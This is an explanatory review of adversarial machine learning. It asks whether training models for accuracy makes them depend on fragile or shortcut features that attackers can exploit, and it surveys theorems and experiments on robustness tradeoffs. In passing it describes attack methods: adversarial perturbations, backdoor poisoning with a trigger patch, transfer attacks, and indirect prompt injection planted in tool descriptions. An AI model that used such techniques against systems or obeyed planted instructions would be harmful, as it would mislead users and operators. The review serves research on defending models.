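# Does specializing AI systems for capability make them depend on inputs that attackers can exploit?

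## What the question asks and what would answer it

An image classifier trained on photographs in which cows almost always stand in pasture can learn to recognize cows by the grass. Anyone who can add or remove grass can then influence the label.

The two halves of this case come from different papers. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial recognition service returned for photographs of cows. The top labels included "cow" for a cow in an alpine pasture, but for one on a beach they included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the reverse error, in which a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep". Both errors are accidents of training data rather than attacks, but an attacker could exploit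 errors of this kind.

Machine-learning models are programs whose behavior comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on such models, have found many ways to make them fail. The question is whether training for a high score itself creates weaknesses. A model trained hard for performance may come to rely on a few cues, faint statistical patterns or outside tools. This reliance is an exploitable dependency if an attacker can change the relevant input in a way that predictably alters the output to the attacker's benefit.

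### Basic terms

A feature is any function of the input that carries information about the right answer, such as the greenness of the lower half of a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this formally for tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an adversary adds to each input the worst change δ from some permitted set, that is, if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a faint pixel pattern that accompanies cats in a dataset may predict "cat"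 very well on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse it with changes that no one would see.

The term shortcut learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and the usual benchmark but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Shape, size and position all solve the task, so finding out which rule the network has learned requires images that differ from the training set, such as one with a star in a moon's corner.

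Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer wanted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background appears with waterbirds in nature, and a photographer's signature might appear with them in a carelessly collected dataset. Both correlations are spurious if the task is to classify the bird, but water would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify the habitat. Shortcuts and non-robust features therefore overlap but are not the same. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows, but an adversary limited to invisible pixel changes can't turn a beach into a meadow, so grass is a robust feature against that adversary.

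*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad definition of an adversarial example, which is any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. One example is a spam message reworded until the filter lets it through. Much of the research uses the term more narrowly, for an input made by slightly altering one that the model gets right, so that the model's answer changes but the right answer doesn't. The standard illustration is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "dog" after an attacker makes every pixel a little brighter or darker.

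A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls attackers white-box if they know the model completely, black-box if they can at most send it queries and see the answers, and gray-box if they fall in between. The permitted changes can be large. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The streamer can crop the picture or add a wide border, because viewers will tolerate both, but the fight must remain watchable.

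Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define its complement, robust error, as the fraction of inputs for which some change of size at most ε makes the classifier's output differ from the correct label. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, but for 40 of those 95 some permitted change produces a wrong answer. Its clean accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 55 percent. Researchers can seldom try every change, so they run an attack and count the errors it causes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, caution that one can never be certain a given attack finds the worst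 case, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

The same work sets out adversarial training, which means training on inputs that are under attack during training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Adversarial training solves a two-level problem:

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

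The inner step searches for the change to the input that raises the current model's loss the most, usually by making many small moves in the direction that increases it. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered input. If the current model labels an altered picture of a cat "dog", that picture goes into training with the label "cat".

### Three meanings of specialization

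In the simplest sense, developers specialize a system when they train it intensively on one objective. Examples include image classifiers trained only for accuracy and the superhuman Go programs that researchers have attacked.

Developers also specialize a general model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on material from one domain. *Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines domain specialization as customizing a language model to a field's data, knowledge, objectives and constraints. *DBES* (2026) describes applications as frequently following a "general-then-specialized" pathway. For example, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) describes separate customer-support models fine-tuned for chatbot replies, meeting summaries and labeling the outcomes of calls.

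Finally, developers can give a model tools without changing its weights. With a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, a language model can look up recent facts, compute exactly and act on other systems (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *Contract2Tool* (2026), a model typically receives a tool as a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Other people may have written the tool's description or the output the model reads. Either can carry an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone planted in material it reads.

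Real systems mix these kinds of specialization. Hu and colleagues describe tool use that comes from prompting alone, from fine-tuning on examples of tool calls, and from reinforcement learning, in which a reward for good results shapes when and how the model calls a tool. Ling and colleagues count the retrieval of outside knowledge as a kind of domain specialization. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because each exposes a different input. Training on one objective may make a model depend on patterns in its training data, and fine-tuning may make it depend on the phrasing and layout of a domain's documents. Some dependence on tools is intended. A developer who gives a model a calculator wants it to accept the calculator's answer, but this dependence becomes a problem when the model accepts a false answer that it would have avoided on its own.

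### Narrow reliance and fragile reliance

A model's reliance on its input is narrow when few parts of the input decide the output, and fragile when small changes to the input can change the output. A model can have either without the other. In an invented example, images have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker may shift every pixel by at most 0.03. One classifier looks only at a corner pixel, which is 0 in every picture of a cow and 1 in every other picture, and splits the classes at 0.5. Its reliance is narrow but not fragile, because the attacker cannot shift that pixel far enough to change the answer. Another classifier uses the average brightness of the whole image, which is 0.52 for cows and 0.48 for everything else, and also splits the classes at 0.5. Its reliance is fragile without being narrow, since blacking out any hundred pixels of a cow picture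 leaves the answer unchanged, but darkening every pixel by 0.03 lowers the average to 0.49 and changes the answer.

Narrow reliance and fragile reliance need different tests. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) tests for narrow reliance by masking 95 percent of an image and checking whether the model still answers confidently from the unaltered remainder. Mądry and colleagues test for fragile reliance with attacks that may change every pixel slightly. A model's result on one test does not determine its result on the other.

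Adversarial training, which is meant to make models less fragile, might also make them rely more on irrelevant cues. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, on which the true label depends, from spurious features, such as the background, which merely accompany it. Suppose the total change an attacker can make is limited. If a model uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate all of the change on them. If the model also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so adversarial training can favor models that use the background. If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can alter the background without changing the core features any less, and using the background then helps only if its features are larger in scale than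 the core ones.

Attackers can also exploit what a model ignores. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 pixels makes a handwritten 3 look like a 5 to people, but the classifier still labels it a 3. The definition of a small, harmless change assumed that the correct answer would stay the same, but here it changes. Relying on only a few features makes this kind of attack easier. If a model labels an image "cow" based on the grass alone, an attacker can replace the cow with a horse without changing the label.

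### Four claims in one

The proposition that specialization for capability makes AI systems exploitable contains four claims:

1. The model relies on a narrow or fragile input.
2. Optimization for capability caused that reliance.
3. An attacker can reach the input.
4. Changing the input gives the attacker a useful result at a bearable cost.

To show that a system relies on an input, an experimenter changes that input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. The beach photographs don't fully meet this standard, because a cow on a beach may also differ from a cow in a pasture in pose, distance and light. The photographs suggest that the background matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the grass.

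It is harder to show that specialization causes the dependence. Geirhos and colleagues write that a network's architecture, training data, loss function (its objective) and optimization procedure together determine which rule it learns. A convolutional network, for example, would not have learned to tell the stars from the moons by position, because its design makes position hard to use. The objective is therefore only one possible cause. Gilmer and colleagues add that attackers can also fool hand-written classification programs and people. So a weakness in a highly optimized model is not evidence that optimization caused it. Testing that requires a comparison with the same kind of model under less or different optimization. Sometimes the attacker causes the weakness. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a few pictures with a small colored patch and a chosen label to the training data, and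 the trained model then gives that label to any picture with the patch.

If the causal claim were false and the other three true, systems would be just as exploitable, but training them less hard would not make them safer.

An attacker's situation determines which inputs they can reach and which errors are useful to them. Someone facing a security camera cannot edit its pixels but can choose what to wear in front of it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) considers an intruder who wants to enter a secure facility by fooling face recognition. The door opens only for people on a list, so the system must mistake the intruder for one of them. This requires a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how many queries it needs, how much money it costs and how likely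 the attacker is to be discovered. An intruder who can follow an employee through the door does not need to fool the camera.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem shows what is possible or unavoidable under its assumptions, but not whether real data and training satisfy them. A controlled experiment can show cause in the setting where it was run. For agents with tools, Zhang (2026) explains in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that running the same tasks with a tool switched on and then off identifies the effect of having the tool. Comparing runs in which the agent chose to call the tool with runs in which it did not can mislead, because the agent's own choices determined the two groups. Even a sound experiment may find only one of several causes. Ilyas and colleagues note that their evidence for non-robust features does not exclude other sources of vulnerability.

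A successful attack proves that a weakness exists under the stated threat model, but not where the weakness came from or how common it is. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, depends on which attempts are counted. A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. Comparisons across many models show only correlation, because a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in size, data and safety training as well as in capability, and any of these could account for a difference in robustness. Incidents give the best evidence of what attacks can do in practice, because someone with a real motive got through a real system using resources they were willing to spend. NIST therefore separates evasions that researchers have demonstrated against commercial products from attacks in the wild. But incident reports rarely include the comparison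 that would identify the cause, and they omit attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed.

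## Theory: must an accurate model rely on fragile features?

The general form of the argument comes from engineering. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) described systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output despite a known hazard. Such systems cope well with expected disturbances but are very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. A power grid, for example, survives most faults, but a small fault can cause a huge cascading failure.

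### The forest-fire model

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards. When trees are placed at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a critical density, where separate clusters of trees begin to join into one that spans the forest. Beyond that density, the yield falls towards zero.

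A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. One procedure that Carlson and Doyle tried starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each at the site that gives the highest expected yield. It produces compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. The yield rises above 0.9, but it depends on details that don't matter in a random forest. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, the large blocks burn far more often than the designer planned.

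A simpler, invented case shows how this helps an attacker. A row of 100 trees has room for one firebreak. Nine in ten sparks land among the first ten trees, and the rest among the other 90. The best place for the firebreak is after the tenth tree, where the average fire burns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 trees, while every fire burns 50 if the firebreak is in the middle. But an arsonist who chooses where to start the fire can burn 90 trees in the optimized row, compared with 50 in the row with the firebreak in the middle.

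Optimization causes the fragility in this model, since a randomly arranged forest lacks it. Giving up some yield also provides protection, and Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly design for less than peak performance for this reason. But they stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system. Whether a classifier must become fragile in a similar way is a separate mathematical question.

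### A task in which accuracy requires fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it must happen in one simple task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 1 features:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is an independent draw from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

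With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if it deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations toward zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

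Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops from about 99.9 percent to about 0.1 percent. The classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95 percent accuracy, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

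Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. The best possible rule for clean data weighs the strong feature together with the average and reaches about 99.95 percent, but the same attack reduces it to about 0.6 percent. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier, however it was trained. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η or more,

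robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not a change to the input. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent robust accuracy, and one with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy, the limit is also 95 percent, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

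The proof is short. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features of an attacked example have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. Then

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

An attacked example whose strong feature is right is indistinguishable from a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get that clean example wrong, which has probability b. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked example whose strong feature is wrong right with probability a. So

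robust accuracy under this attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

For p of at least one half, this is never more than p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound. Intuitively, a classifier can exceed 95 percent accuracy only by predicting against the strong feature when that feature is wrong, and the attacker can make almost any example look like one of those cases.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training produces the fragile classifier. Their result is for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and assumes the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 here). Minimizing the ordinary loss gives more than 99 percent clean accuracy and less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Minimizing the adversarial loss gives a classifier that ignores the weak features and whose clean and robust accuracy are both p. Optimizing for accuracy therefore causes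 the weakness in this task.

The accurate model here relies on many inputs and the robust model on just one. The theorem is therefore about reliance on fragile inputs, not on a small number of them, and protecting the model against small shifts makes it rely on fewer inputs. This leaves the robust model more exposed to an attacker who can change only one feature, but by as much as 2. Reversing the strong feature cuts the robust classifier's accuracy from 95 percent to zero, while changing one weak feature by 2 moves the average of all 10,000 by only 0.0002.

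The same narrowing appears in trained models. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the strength of the attack. Adversarially trained networks also drop non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes that this happens because each feature the attack flips adds to the training loss, and these features interfere more with others when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

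### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but an attacker can make it mislabel 40 of those 95 with changes no larger than ε, its natural error is 5 percent, its boundary error is 40 percent, and its robust error is 45 percent. The averaging classifier in the previous example has a natural error of about 0.1 percent and a boundary error of about 99.7 percent.

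The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply a tradeoff, which exists only if reducing one term increases the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it does. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers "positive" is wrong 50 percent of the time with or without an attack, so its natural error is higher but its robust error is lower.

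This example depends on a questionable definition of error, which compares the classifier's answer with the original input's label. When an attacker moves an input into the next stripe, the correct label changes and the striped classifier gives the new one, but the definition counts this as an error. The same problem arises with Tramèr and colleagues' altered handwritten 3, which people read as a 5. A tradeoff of this kind is weak evidence about attacks that leave the correct label unchanged.

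Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES. It minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the output when the input changes by up to ε. The penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, and the developer sets its weight according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

The stripes touch each other, but if real classes have gaps between them, a classifier can place its boundary in the gap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a group of classes from ImageNet (a large photograph collection). They measured the distance between two images as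 the largest difference at any one pixel.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of very noisy images and duplicates from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The remaining images of different classes are all more than twice the attack size, ε, apart, so any two of them could each be changed by ε without becoming identical.

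They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to make no errors, even when an attacker changes inputs by less than half the gap. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can measure an input's distance to the nearest member of each class and choose the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the other classes, so the classifier still answers "cat".

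From this, Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification. They objected that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and overlap. They also noted that the bound applies only if the attack is at least as large as the distance between a weak feature's two means, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the gaps they measured between classes.

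The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because examples with many features are nearly always far apart. A dataset drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' own distribution would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that distribution can be both very accurate and robust. In the worked example above, two examples of opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while the attack shifts each feature by only 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible inputs, while they measured particular datasets. Constructing the ideal classifier also requires knowing every possible cat picture, which no training set provides.

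Human vision gives a better reason to think that robust classifiers exist. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose changes too small for people to notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy, but not at the higher accuracy the best models reach on those benchmarks.

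### A shortage of data

Even if a robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for another task with normal distributions. The two classes have opposite centers, and each of the d features is moderately informative but noisy. Even if the noise grows with d, up to a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for 99 percent robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d, except against very small attacks, so going from 10,000 features to a million multiplies it by ten. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer examples than a constant times ε²√d / log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half.

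The gap arises because noise in the learned weights matters more under attack. A classifier learned from one example has weights equal to the true class center plus noise. On a clean input, the errors from different weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. An attacker can push each feature in the direction that does the most harm given its weight, so the effects of the noise add up. More examples average the noise away, and with unlimited data the learned classifier is both accurate and robust, whereas the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found persists however much data there is.

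The extra data needed for robustness depends on the task and the model's design. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a task in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying removes this need, because small changes to the input then have no effect. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, which may explain why robust models did well on it early on.

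Results on photographs fit the idea that there is too little training data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 44 percent of attacked test images, so much of the resistance it learned did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

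The additional data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether the prediction stays the same under attack, which can be checked without labels. But the amount of data needed may still be impractical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential number of examples.

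A shortage of data can also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues studied linear regression, in which the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, and assumed that the true weights are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They found that adding correctly labelled, altered examples to the training data can still make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Suppose the prediction depends on two inputs, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the original data doesn't constrain either weight. Training produces the smallest weights that fit the data, so both are 0. If we add one example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second, which was correct before. If the second input varies much more than the first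 in ordinary use, the predictions get worse overall.

This problem disappears when there are enough added examples to determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in this linear setting, it can also be avoided with robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained model predicts the outputs for unlabeled inputs and the robust model learns to match them. On CIFAR-10, they found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the labeled dataset grew.

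More data does not always close that gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. The trend on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other datasets.

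### A shortage of parameters

A model may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A low constant means that small changes to the input have small effects. For n training examples with d features each, and a model with P parameters, they proved that fitting the data closely enough requires

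Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/P).

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples with d features each, but about nd are needed to fit them smoothly. Suppose there are a million examples with 1,000 features each. A model with a million parameters can fit them, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √1,000, or 32. Lowering that minimum to about 1 takes a billion parameters.

The proof counts functions. When inputs have many features, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so any particular one is very unlikely to match n noisy labels. The probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the number of features and L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least about nd/L².

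The theorem assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the model has partly memorized it, fitting the training data with an error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer might avoid the theorem's conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Within this theory, a small model becomes fragile because training continues past that point, not because accuracy on new data requires fragile features. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a model with nd parameters may still be fragile.

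Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid the limit. Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate, which they called highly speculative, that robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The models researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends Bubeck and Sellke's theorem from models that predict a number to classifiers, and again finds that fitting the data stably takes on the order of nd parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the result for two-layer networks without limiting the size of the weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

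### Where the two sides differ

These theorems don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions. The most important difference is whether the attack destroys the evidence for the right answer. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, it largely does. A shift of 0.06 in one feature is small, but over 10,000 features it adds up to a straight-line distance of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, which is exactly the distance between the centers of the two classes' weak features. Even an ideal observer would usually misjudge the attacked example. In the settings of Yang, Schmidt and Raghunathan, a classifier that withstands the attack exists but is hard to find.

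Theoretical work from 2026 supports both sides. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the network design behind language models. The model learns from examples in its prompt to classify data drawn from overlapping normal distributions. Outside a special case, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

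*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more favorable result for two-class problems in which the classifier can take almost any shape. The greatest distance between the robust classifier and the most accurate possible one is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate one is. But a classifier within a small distance of the most accurate one can still have a high error rate. In the striped example, the classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, even though the region it labels positive extends only ε beyond the positive stripes.

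The two sides disagree about the cause. If an accurate model must use fragile features, then pushing for higher accuracy creates the weakness, and it comes with the last few percentage points of accuracy. In the worked example, a developer who accepts 95 percent accuracy instead of 99.9 avoids it entirely. If the cause is too little data or too few parameters, ordinary training produces fragile models because accuracy needs less of both than robustness does. More data and larger models, which also make systems more capable, could then make them more robust. The theorems can't settle which account fits real images or text, since nobody knows the distributions those come from. They also don't predict which of several useful features a real network will learn, since networks often favor simple ones.

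Only one of these theoretical works addresses specialization by name. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analyzed a simplified language model that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved that the change in tasks it can safely tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of a measure of its size. They also remark that a model more specialized to its pretraining data may be more fragile when an adversary changes the tasks. In their equations, however, the model they call specialized relies less on what it learned in pretraining and more on the examples in the prompt. Their analysis links fragility to reliance on the prompt, which an attacker may be able to write, rather than to specialization in the usual sense.

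## Experiments on whether attacks exploit real patterns in the data

The theorems do not establish whether real photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, or whether classifiers learn them in ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tested both. They hypothesized that a classifier trained only for accuracy uses any useful feature f, meaning one with E[y · f(x)] > 0, whether or not it is robust. An attack would then work by reversing features that predict the label. Alternatively, attacks might exploit flaws in a particular trained model that are unrelated to what cats or ships look like.

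### Learning from images that look mislabeled

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and alter the image slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

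If a picture of a cat has been altered so that the first classifier labels it a deer, its label in the new training set is "deer". Nearly the whole set looks mislabeled to a person, and only the alteration connects each picture to its label. If the alteration only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the new classifier might learn to detect the alteration, but this would not help it recognize a deer in an ordinary photograph. It can do that only if the alteration resembles something in real photographs of deer.

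One version of the experiment used random target classes. The other always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". In this second version, visible shapes predict the new label y, so a classifier could do well in training by learning to call cat shapes "deer", but it would then fail on ordinary test images. In the two-class notation, E[y · f(x)] is negative for robust features and positive for non-robust ones.

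| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be correct for 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier trained with next-class targets gave the correct label for 43.7 percent of test images and the next class's label for 16.2 percent, so it relied more on the alterations than on the visible shapes. As a check, Ilyas and colleagues built the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, whose answers seldom change when an image is altered slightly. A new classifier trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8 percent of test images and the next class's label for 65.5 percent, so it learned from the shapes when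 the data lacked strongly predictive but fragile cues.

The same hypothesis could explain why attacks transfer, so that an image altered to fool one model often fools another. Two models trained on similar data would learn some of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images, and the designs that learned the most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often. Transfer helps attackers who cannot inspect their target, since they can build an attack on their own model.

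### Removing the fragile features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels to minimize

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖,

where x′ is the adjusted image and g gives the values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained classifier. The adjusted image received the label of x. Because the starting image had no connection with that label, only features used by the robust classifier should predict it. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary classifier. They then ran ordinary training on both.

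| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" data | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robust" data | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Here ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Changing the data alone raised robust accuracy from about 4 to 48 percent against the weaker attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. Adversarial training still achieved far higher robust accuracy.

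### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do not use shared features. An ordinary targeted attack on a classifier f reduces the loss L(f, x, t), where t is the target class. Nakkiran instead reduced

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the correct label and the fᵢ are ten other classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The altered image has to fool f while the other ten still classify it correctly.

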